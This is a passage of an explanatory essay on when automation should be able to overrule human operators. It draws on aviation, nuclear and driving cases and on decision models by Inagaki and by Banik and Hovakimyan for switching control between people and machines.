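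In June 1993, Airbus issued a software change that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the control wheel with 15 kilograms of force. The change would probably have saved China Airlines flight 140. Airbus classed it as "recommended", so the airline put it off until the computers needed repair. French regulators made it compulsory four months after the crash.

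### An autopilot that hid the problem

In February 1985, another China Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 on flight 006, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its rightmost engine lost power. The thrust from the other three pulled the aircraft to the right. A pilot flying by hand would have corrected this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, so it turned the control wheel steadily to the left. The captain left the autopilot on while he and the flight engineer dealt with the engine and the falling airspeed.

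The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) traces the accident second by second from flight recorder data. The engine failed completely at about 10:12:42. By 10:13:43, the wheel had reached 22.9 degrees left, the most the autopilot could command, and the aircraft began to roll slowly right. It passed through wings-level at 10:13:58. When the captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, the aircraft was banked 64 degrees right. It rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control at 9,500 feet. The forces tore off parts of the tail. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

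Inagaki uses the case to show how silent automation can be, and in his short account the aircraft rolls when the captain disconnects the autopilot. The flight recorder shows that most of the trouble came before that. For about the first minute after the engine failed, the autopilot did hide the problem, because the wings stayed nearly level and the turned control wheel was the only sign of how much it was correcting. After that, the captain's main attitude instrument showed the growing bank, but he was watching the airspeed. The NTSB gave his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

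This was a bad trade of control because the captain took over an aircraft that was already close to being uncontrollable, and he thought he was only correcting its speed. The procedure in his training manual was to trim the rudder until the wheel was centred and then disconnect the autopilot. Doing so would have shown him how much correction the aircraft needed. An alert when the autopilot reached its limit would have given him 67 seconds' notice. The crew of the ATR-72 that crashed near Chicago in 1994 were surprised in much the same way, but their autopilot disconnected itself.

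### One number with two meanings

A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine interprets the same input. On the Airbus A320, pilots controlled the autopilot's descent with one knob and read the number in one small window. A push-button set whether the number was an angle or a speed, so "-3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees in one mode, and "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in the other.

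On the night of 20 January 1992, the crew of an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg had just had to change their landing plan. According to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the captain intended a slope of 3.3 degrees, which needs a descent of about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead. About 45 seconds later, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

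In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation could not prove that the captain had used the wrong mode. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* lists the Commission's two remaining explanations: a mistake with the mode or the number, which the Commission rated "quite probable", and a fault in the control panel, which it rated very improbable. The Commission thought the control's design encouraged mix-ups that could be catastrophic if nobody caught them.

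The pilots could have stopped the descent at any moment, and the window showed which mode was active, but they did not notice anything wrong. They had barely spoken to each other and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. Air Inter had not fitted the A320 with a ground-proximity warning, partly because early versions gave so many false alarms. The window now shows "-3300" for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which is much harder to mistake for an angle.

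A machine can also change mode by itself. In 1994, an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test of how its autopilot handled an engine failure. By Inagaki's account, the autopilot had calculated how to level off at 2,000 feet while the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute on two engines. Eight seconds after take-off, the crew cut one engine to idle just as the autopilot switched to the mode for levelling off, which did not limit how far the nose could rise. The aircraft could now climb at only 2,000 feet a minute, so the autopilot kept pitching it up to reach the rate it had calculated. The pilots saw that something was wrong but did not know what, and the captain disconnected the autopilot too late.

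Drivers can face a milder version of this problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. If a third car cuts in, the driver may assume that the system is now following the new car when it is still following the first. Inagaki suggests that designers list every combination of the car the system is following and the car the driver believes it is following, then trace how each mismatch could lead to a collision.

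### Two instructions at Überlingen

A person can also receive opposite instructions from a machine and another person. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance computer (TCAS) on the Tupolev instructed its crew to climb, while the one on the Boeing instructed its crew to descend. Both crews descended. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing everyone on board.

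The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. He did not know that TCAS had given the crew the opposite instruction, because TCAS did not report its advice to the ground. The crew had reason to follow him, since international guidance was unclear on which instruction should prevail and their flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition to it. A year and a half earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had advised them to climb.

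In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

Giving TCAS priority over the controller was right because the two aircraft's units agree on opposite directions, so, as Inagaki notes, a crew that does the reverse of its instruction takes a great risk. This does not mean that computers generally have better judgment than controllers. A rule that controllers always prevail would not have prevented this collision, because the controller had instructed only the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew, with no instruction from the ground, would still have followed TCAS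 down into the Tupolev's path.

### Moving control by rule

The TCAS rule fixes the priority in advance for one kind of conflict. *Adaptive automation* lets control move between person and machine during operation, according to rules about the situation or the person's state. It is the broader idea behind adaptive allocation, which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found to improve monitoring. Adaptive automation came out of an American air force project at the University of Illinois in 1974, where researchers found that a pilot and a computer could each choose a reasonable course of action and still conflict. Inagaki groups the rules by what triggers the change in control.

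| Trigger | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event | Control moves when something specified happens, such as an incoming attack | Simple to build | Ignores how busy this particular operator is |
| Measured workload | Sensors or test scores track the operator, for example through heart rate, pupil size or errors | Fits the individual | Often reacts only after performance has dropped, and people may dislike being monitored |
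| A model of the operator | Software predicts when the person will have too much to do | Can act in advance | Good models are hard to build |

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships, has used event rules. In one mode, operators do everything. In another, the system prepares the weapon but a person must press the fire button. In a third, the system fires by itself, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft also uses an event trigger.

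Laboratory experiments in the 1990s, which Inagaki reviews, tested whether the person or the computer should switch between manual and automatic control. Participants steered, monitored gauges and managed resources at the same time. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate the steering. In a later experiment, performance was slightly worse when the computer decided. But Harris and colleagues found that switching by the computer might work better when the workload could jump suddenly. They also found that tired people were less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to.

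The last result supports an argument by William Rouse, one of the field's founders, that a person with enough spare attention to switch on help and supervise it could probably do without it. The argument against letting the computer decide when to switch is that it can decide wrongly, and if people have to watch for its mistakes, they have another task.

Switching control too often can also do harm. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a steering task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Other experimenters found that short cycles had benefits, or both benefits and drawbacks. These were small laboratory tasks, so the results show that the timing of a switch matters but don't give designers an interval to use in a cockpit.

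Adaptive automation can also recreate the confusion at Toulouse, because a person who misunderstands the rule for moving control will not expect the change. One remedy is for operators to tell the computer what they plan to do. In experiments, this produced a more accurate shared understanding than having the computer predict the operator's actions, but it gave the operator more work. Inagaki doubts that the person should always decide when control moves, and has proved that authority should sometimes pass to the computer when an engine fails during take-off.

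### Sharing or trading a steering wheel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) directly compared sharing and trading control in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. In a driving simulator, 24 people repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept its speed at 50 km/h and helped to steer. On every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to prevent a crash.

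In the shared version, the driver and the car both steered continuously, and each could sense the other's force on the wheel. In the traded version, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the car began to take it back once the driver had not pushed for more than a second. Each person drove four times with each version, then rated from 1 to 10 how much control they felt they had.

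Sharing control gave better safety results. Drivers kept a longer margin before a collision with the motorcyclist, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their strongest push on the wheel was lighter. They also reacted much faster, but the researchers timed reactions differently in the two versions, so that difference is harder to interpret. The researchers found no clear difference in how much the driver and the car steered against each other. In both versions, the more this happened, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions.

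The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from one university's community. They could not brake, and neither version was as refined as a commercial system. George and colleagues call the results preliminary evidence for their method of measurement, not findings about drivers in general.

The ratings measure how much control people felt they had, not how much they actually had. Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to give higher ratings, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like being in charge than an early, small one. If so, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to whether they will act in time.

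## When should a machine be able to overrule a person?

When a person may not act in time, a designer can let the machine act on its own or refuse a command that looks dangerous. Either choice takes final authority away from the person, if only for a few seconds. Many aviation researchers think designers should almost never do this. Their doctrine, *human-centred automation*, treats automation as a tool that a person directs. Charles Billings of NASA is one of its best-known advocates.

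### Why the person should have the last word

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) bases its requirements on US regulations, which make the captain responsible for the safety of the flight and give the captain almost unlimited authority to protect it. Billings argues that captains must be involved in the flight to command it, and need information about the flight to be involved. They also need information about the automation, because it can fail, and it must normally behave predictably so that pilots can spot a failure. Billings also wants the automation to monitor pilots for errors, which requires information about what they are trying to do.

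His second argument is that people can deal with events that designers did not foresee. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. There was no procedure for this because engineers had thought it practically impossible. The crew worked out how to steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) makes the same argument for air traffic control. A 2017 NASA study of different crew sizes, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that pilots' adaptability was instrumental in recovering from abnormal conditions.

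Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, quotes a principle shared by Billings and the researcher David Woods, that the human "must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes "Defer to People" among fourteen design rules, which the researchers drew from about 120 articles and then revised with practising designers. They argue that users must be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does, and cite the 737 MAX as an example of what happens when users can't. They acknowledge that the rules still need testing in practice.

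The argument from responsibility shows only that authority and responsibility should go together. Lawmakers could also achieve that by making the captain less responsible for what the machine does. The argument from unforeseen events is stronger, but it does not apply to dangers that engineers understand well, such as stalls and collisions with mountains, unless the machine's sensors are wrong.

Billings allowed for exceptions, telling designers not to remove the pilot's power to exceed normal limits "without truly compelling reasons". He thought one system went too far, an engine controller that cut an engine to idle if it spun too fast, whether or not the other engines were working. A pilot who has already lost one engine may prefer to keep the second running, even at the risk of damaging it.

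### The ways a person can fail

The argument for letting a machine overrule a person is that people can be too slow, mistaken, unconscious or malicious. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions between 1993 and 2001 for which it had detailed records. In 37.9% of them, the driver neither braked nor steered, so an automatic brake would have had no command to overrule.

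Other people act, but do the wrong thing. Billings reports two flights on which pilots shut off the fuel to both engines soon after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls. In such a case, a machine would have been right to block the command.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing answered this question differently when they designed *envelope protection*, the flight software that keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, angle and load. Airbus gave the A320, which entered service in 1988, *hard limits*, which pilots cannot exceed in normal operation. Boeing gave the 777, which entered service in 1995, *soft limits*, which pilots can exceed by using more force on the controls.

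| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | Stops at 67 degrees | Past 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back |
| Near a stall | Pulling the stick fully back gives the largest safe angle of attack and no more | The column becomes heavier to pull |
| Load with the flaps up | Stops at 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g) | The pilot can exceed 2.5 g |
| How to get past the limits | Switch off some of the computers | Push or pull harder |

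The A320's 67-degree bank limit roughly matches its load limit, because a level turn at that angle produces a load of about 2.6 g (1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle). The A320 drops most of its limits if its computers lose reliable data, as the similar A330 did on Air France flight 447.

Billings preferred soft limits, which pilots can override, because hard limits give designers, not pilots, final authority. He thought a pilot might very occasionally need to strain an aircraft beyond its limits to save it. He cited a crew that banked a wide-body airliner 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several crews that exceeded the legal load limits and recovered their aircraft, though with damage. The China Airlines 747 that fell 30,000 feet in 1985 was probably one of these aircraft.

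These examples are weaker than they look. A level turn at 50 degrees needs only about 1.6 g, so an A320 would have allowed it. A hard bank limit would probably have kept the 747 from rolling onto its back, so its captain would not have needed such a violent recovery.

The main advantage of hard limits is that a pilot can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the wing is to a stall. In January 2009 an A320 lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The NTSB found that the limits let the captain hold the stick fully back just above the water without stalling, although they weakened his last nose-up commands.

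The same kind of protection caused an accident at Bilbao in February 2001. An A320 met strong gusts just before landing, and the software kept the nose from rising although both pilots were pulling back. The aircraft hit the runway hard and its nose gear collapsed, but nobody died. Spanish investigators blamed a combination of gusts and control movements that the designers had not considered, and Airbus changed the software.

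Accident records can expose faulty logic, as they did at Bilbao, but they cannot show which kind of limit is safer overall. Billings noted in 1991 that the relevant emergencies were too rare for that. Suppose that, over the same number of flights, aircraft with one kind of limit had four accidents in which the limit mattered and aircraft with the other kind had two. If the two designs were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. Fleets also differ in airlines, routes and training, and the records omit most of the flights on which a limit prevented a stall.

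Researchers in Japan tested hard and soft protection on car drivers who were about to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Hard protection prevented collisions, but some drivers would not accept it because the car acted against their intentions. With soft protection, drivers could still crash if they misunderstood which object the car was reacting to.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again less than three minutes later. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report, at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many hit the ceiling because they had not fastened their seat belts.

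One of the three units that supplied the aircraft's air data had begun to send brief false readings, some of which put the angle of attack at about 50 degrees. Airbus had anticipated false spikes, so when a reading jumped, the flight control computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it as a valid reading. When this happened, two protective functions together moved the elevator 10 degrees nose-down, close to the most this flaw could produce.

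The captain pulled back on his stick immediately and later said that the aircraft did not respond at first. A soft limit might have given him control slightly sooner, but it would probably not have prevented most of the injuries, which happened almost at once. A better filter for the false readings would have prevented the injuries, and Airbus later installed one. The bureau found no other case of this flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s. If the protection prevented even a few stalls, the harm from this flaw was small by comparison, but nobody knows how many it prevented.

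A Lufthansa crew had more time to deal with a similar problem in November 2014. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on their A321 froze at nearly the same wrong value, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft began to descend against the pilots' commands and lost 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and nobody was hurt. They then consulted the airline's engineers and switched off some of the air data units, which removed the protection.

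### Fighters that pull themselves up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes that November and December, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

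The computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and continually predicts the path an automatic recovery would take. Only when this path touches the terrain profile does the system intervene, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at 5 g, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. Because it acts only at the last moment, it seldom interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

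Thuloweit's article describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g in an F-16. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the dive and radioed him to recover. The instructor had noticed the danger, understood it and decided what to do, but he could not move the trainee's controls. Auto GCAS could move them, and it saved the trainee.

Air Combat Command counts 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

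The F-22 has a version that works differently. The Air Force Safety Center credits that version with three saves, but Lockheed Martin confirms only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The highest of these counts add up to 16 pilots saved. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but the laboratory also developed the system. The US Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

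This success is compatible with Billings's position, because a conscious pilot who can override the system still has final authority. The system changes what happens when the pilot does nothing, which is easier to reconcile with human-centred automation than a hard limit is.

### Operators who cut back the cooling

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, people overruled automation that had responded correctly. A relief valve had stuck open, and water was escaping from the reactor's cooling system. About two minutes into the accident, as the pressure fell, two emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water.

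The operators judged how full the system was by the water level in one tank, the pressuriser. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators thought it was rising because the system had too much water, so about two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they shut one down and cut back the flow from the other. Over the next few hours, the water fell below the top of the reactor core and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

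The operators had plenty of time, but it didn't help because they kept interpreting new readings in light of their first diagnosis. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. The accident therefore supports both sides, since a person made a correction that the automation could not make.

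Many newer reactors follow the *30-minute rule*. In any accident the plant is designed to withstand, the safety systems must cope for the first 30 minutes without any operator action. German regulators have long applied the rule. The EPR, a French and German reactor design, gives operators 30 minutes before they must act in the control room and an hour before they must act elsewhere in the plant.

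The rule gives operators time to think but does not forbid them to act sooner, so it would not have stopped the Three Mile Island operators from cutting back the pumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements go further and require the protection system to prevent operator actions that would make it ineffective, without counteracting correct ones. Such a system needs a way to tell correct actions from wrong ones. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave operators a simple test, telling them to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was a set margin below its boiling point.

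### A pilot who meant to crash

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

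The A320's hard limits did not prevent the crash, because the plane's speed, bank and load stayed within them throughout the descent. The ground-proximity system could only sound a warning. An automatic pull-up that nobody could override would probably have saved everyone. A pull-up with an override, like the F-16's, might not have, because the co-pilot could have disabled it. This is a difficult case for the doctrine that humans should have final authority, because in practice the doctrine gives that authority to whoever is at the controls.

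After the attacks of 11 September 2001, manufacturers strengthened cockpit doors and let the pilots inside block anyone from entering, including crew members who knew the emergency code. This lockout protects pilots from hijackers, but on flight 9525 it kept the captain out. European regulators responded by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, so that someone else could intervene. They did not give the machine more authority. A pull-up system that a malicious pilot cannot switch off would also stop an honest pilot from overriding it when its terrain data were wrong.

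### What the answer depends on

The case for letting a machine overrule a person is stronger when there is less time to act. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, suggests that automation should take control when a person has to act within a well-defined period, if only to give the person time to recover. It adds that designers would still have to decide how long the automation should wait. Inagaki contrasts a pilot, who gets a ground-collision warning 20 to 30 seconds ahead, with a driver, who may get a collision warning only a few seconds ahead. The pilot can check the warning before deciding what to do, but the driver often cannot.

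Inagaki also notes that airline pilots train continually and most drivers do not, which supports giving machines more authority in cars than in aircraft. However, skill helps mainly in emergencies people have trained for. The operators at Three Mile Island were professionals, but their training had taught them to fear overfilling the system. The pilots who descended against their computer's instruction at Überlingen were also professionals.

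Designers can also trust some sources of data more than others. Terrain hardly changes, so a stored map is a fairly safe basis for an automatic pull-up. An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane outside the aircraft that can freeze or give false readings, and even three of them did not protect the Lufthansa flight. It is therefore reasonable to give a machine more authority to avoid a mountain than to prevent a stall.

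Finally, the case for letting a machine block a person's command is stronger when the command would cause irreversible harm. An unnecessary pull-up lasts a few seconds and leaves the aircraft higher, and operators can later drain extra water from a reactor, but nobody can undo a crash or a melted core. Irreversibility is also a reason to limit automation. Billings reports that when Douglas designed the MD-11 airliner, it did not fully automate any task with an irreversible effect on the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

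The hardest cases are those with very little time and unreliable sensors, because the person may be too slow and the machine may be wrong. Designers can then limit the machine's action so that a mistake does little harm. Boeing did this when it redesigned MCAS to let pilots always overpower it with the column. But some actions have to be large to work. If engineers cannot make the sensors for such an action reliable enough, they should follow Bainbridge's advice and not build the system.

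## Can the better holder of authority be calculated?

The time available, the reliability of the sensors and the risk of irreversible harm all affect who should make the final decision. Inagaki used these factors in a calculation for one aviation decision, whether to stop or continue a take-off after an engine alarm. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide.

### One or two seconds on the runway

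Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway length and the conditions that day. If an engine fails below V1, the crew stops. If it fails later, they take off on the remaining power and return to land. V1 is the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to stop and still stay on the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still be 35 feet up at the runway's end.

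The rule is easy to follow well below V1. Australian Aviation's *Rex Saab in aborted take-off had engine damage, says ATSB* (2026) describes a typical case from October 2025, in which the left engine of an airliner with 23 passengers failed before V1 and the pilots stopped and taxied off the runway.

Deciding whether to abort the takeoff is much harder close to V1. According to Inagaki, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alarm may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

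Pilots reject about one take-off in 3,000, and about one rejected take-off in 1,000 ends in an overrun, according to figures in Inagaki's paper in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999). That is about one overrun in three million take-offs. In 58% of these overruns, the crew started to stop after V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of the overruns by continuing the take-off or by using the brakes and other stopping devices correctly.

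### Inagaki's model

Inagaki compares the *expected loss* when different parties decide. He calculates it by multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The outcomes he counts are an overrun after a late stop, an unnecessary stop, and a mistaken take-off that forces the crew to dump fuel and make an emergency landing.

In the model, an engine alarm has just sounded, and it may be false. The pilot needs time to respond and may judge the alarm correctly, judge it wrongly, or hesitate, unable to tell. Inagaki considers two policies for a pilot who hesitates, assuming that the engine has failed or assuming that it is working. He then works out whether the pilot or the automation does better at each stage of the take-off run.

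| When the alarm sounds | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, even allowing for delays and mistakes |
| Nearer V1, where a pilot can stop in time only by not hesitating | Depends on the numbers |
| Almost at V1, where the computer can still begin to stop in time but no pilot can | Depends on the numbers |
| Almost at V1, where neither can begin to stop in time | The computer |

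The pilot's advantage at low speed presumably comes from recognising some of the false alarms, when a short delay does little harm. The pilot is at a disadvantage in the last row because the engine failed before V1, so the rule seems to call for a stop, and the pilot may not realise that it is already too late to stop. At that stage, Inagaki allows the computer only to continue the take-off, because he thought no pilot would accept a computer that braked while the pilot was trying to fly.

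He also found that a hesitating pilot never does worse, at any stage, by assuming that the engine is working. The reason is fairly clear near V1, where hesitation has used up the time for a safe stop but an airliner can normally climb with one engine out.

### A simplified example

The example below is much cruder than Inagaki's model, and its numbers are invented. The computer stops the aircraft at every alarm. A share *q* of the alarms are true, so it stops for nothing in the remaining 1 − *q*, and each unnecessary stop costs *U*. The pilot always decides correctly when not hesitating, but hesitates with probability *h*, and each hesitation costs *L* on average. The expected losses are:

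computer: (1 − q) × U

pilot: h × L

Suppose that 80% of the alarms are true and that the pilot hesitates one time in ten.

| | U | L | Computer's loss | Pilot's loss | Better holder of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Pilot |
| Near V1 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Computer |

Neither the pilot nor the alarm has changed between the two rows. Hesitating has become ten times as costly, while an unnecessary stop has become only twice as costly. In general, the computer should have authority when

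h × L > (1 − q) × U

With these values of *q* and *h*, authority should move from the pilot to the automation once a hesitation does more than twice as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Near V1, the pilot becomes the better choice again if hesitations fall below 4%, or if fewer than half of the alarms are true.

Unlike Inagaki's computer, this one can stop the aircraft near V1. It fits the third row of his table, where the computer can still stop in time and the better holder of authority depends on the numbers.

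### A better message, or a computer that can take over

Designers who want to leave the pilot in charge can try to reduce the hesitation. The usual alarm indicates only that an engine has failed, so the pilot has to work out whether to stop (before V1) or continue (after it). Inagaki also proved that such warnings do not work well for reducing these accidents. If the display instead showed "Go" or "Abort", the pilot in his model would do as well as the computer in the last row of the table.

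In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found experimentally that "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. In a related experiment that year, they used a two-engine aircraft simulator to compare the better messages with movable authority. In one condition, people made every decision, while in the other the computer could take over and continue the take-off when it judged that nobody could begin to stop before V1. Inagaki reports that some people overran the runway even with the better messages, but nobody did when authority could move.

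The absence of overruns is not very surprising, since a computer that takes over whenever it is too late to stop prevents most late stops by design. The overruns by people who had the right instruction in front of them are more informative. One likely reason for them is that "Abort" can be correct when it appears and wrong a second later. Inagaki and colleagues argued that such short-lived advice may also affect people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and proposed a display to show how quickly the advice was expiring.

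In another of Inagaki's experiments, in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, thirty students ran a simulated heating plant whose pipes sometimes leaked or broke. The computer's warnings were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time. In one mode the computer could only advise, and in the other it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant without being asked.

Far more accidents happened when the computer could only advise. But less reliable warnings led to more false shutdowns, and Inagaki concluded that people should keep control where the aim is to avoid them. People also lost less water than the computer when a leak was small, especially if the warnings were reliable. When a pipe broke completely, the computer did better whether or not the warnings were reliable. The simplified formula predicts this pattern, because a broken pipe makes delay more harmful and a poor alarm makes automatic action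 riskier.

### When the person does not respond

Inagaki and Sheridan used probability theory to extend the argument to cars. They maintain that whether a person should always have final authority depends on the context, because people's abilities are limited, and that a car should sometimes take control based on how it interprets the road and the driver's behaviour. Inagaki had earlier given the example of a car that warns of an obstacle ahead on a dark night, while the driver, who is going fast, sees nothing and does not slow down. The car must then either brake or leave the decision to the driver.

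A driver who does nothing may be asleep, or may have looked carefully and found the road clear. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the warnings are true. Drivers fail to brake for 10% of real obstacles, and they ignore 90% of false warnings. After a warning that the driver ignores, the chance that the obstacle is real is

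(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The driver's silence reduces the chance from 80% to 31%. The car should still brake if a crash is more than about 2.3 times as bad as braking for nothing, which it usually is. But if a camera shows that the driver's eyes are closed, the silence is no evidence about the road, and the chance stays at 80%. A car that monitors its driver can therefore decide much better when to intervene.

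Inagaki and a colleague also simulated a driver who uses adaptive cruise control when the car in front brakes hard. They compared a car that only warns the driver, one that warns and then brakes if the driver does not respond, and one that warns and brakes at the same time. The car that only warned had significantly more accidents than either of the others. The simulated driver became less vigilant as the cruise control kept working, but at a rate the modellers had assumed.

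Inagaki argues that a machine may act without an order in an emergency if the operator has approved that kind of life-saving action beforehand. This condition makes such interventions easier to reconcile with human authority. The argument works for a pilot who has trained with the system but is less convincing for a driver who has never read the car's manual.

### A 2026 method for human-robot teams

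Inagaki's take-off model covers a single decision. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) calculates who should have control at every step of a task in which a robot normally works by itself and a person can override it. The method works backwards from the end of the task, comparing the cost of the remaining steps with the robot in control and with the person in control. *D* is the reduction in cost from having the person in control.

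Changing control has a price too. The person has to pay attention and take over, which costs *s*, and a request from the robot costs *r*. The person may also fail to take over unless the robot asks, so the method includes *t*, the chance that a person acting alone does so. The person and robot then have three options:

- Leave the robot in control, which saves nothing and costs nothing.
- Let the person override without a request, which saves t × D on average and costs s.
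- Agree on a handover, which always works, saves D and costs s + r.

An override is better than doing nothing if D is more than s ÷ t, and better than an agreed handover if D is less than r ÷ (1 − t). Both can be true only if t is at least s ÷ (s + r). In Banik and Hovakimyan's test, s is 0.3 and r is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If t is 0.7, meaning the person has a 70% chance of taking over, an override is the best of the three choices when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67. When D is higher than that, the robot should ask for a handover.

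Their rule seems to contain a mistake for people who are unlikely to step in. When t is 0.3, it leaves the robot in control until D reaches s ÷ t, which is 1. But under the costs they assign, an agreed handover is worth making as soon as D exceeds s + r, which is 0.5. A robot that followed the published rule would ask for help too late from the people who most need to be asked.

The method is still a useful addition to Inagaki's. It accounts for the drawbacks of the handover itself, and it represents the person's readiness to intervene as a number that can change during the task. If that number is below the threshold, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator or making it easier to take over.

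They also propose estimating *t* while the system runs, by counting how often the person overrides the robot when it has not asked for help. But as with the silent driver, inaction is ambiguous. An attentive person who sees nothing wrong will not override, so the estimate could make a careful supervisor of a good robot look inattentive.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a set height over three seconds, with a computer program simulating the person. Over 1,000 runs the average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the robot did. The method therefore reduced the cost by 6% and 11%, although their conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far off target, cost 55.3, worse than never switching. That is a reason to be wary of switching control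 on error alone. There is little reason to rely on the size of the reductions until somebody tries the method with real people.

### Where the numbers come from

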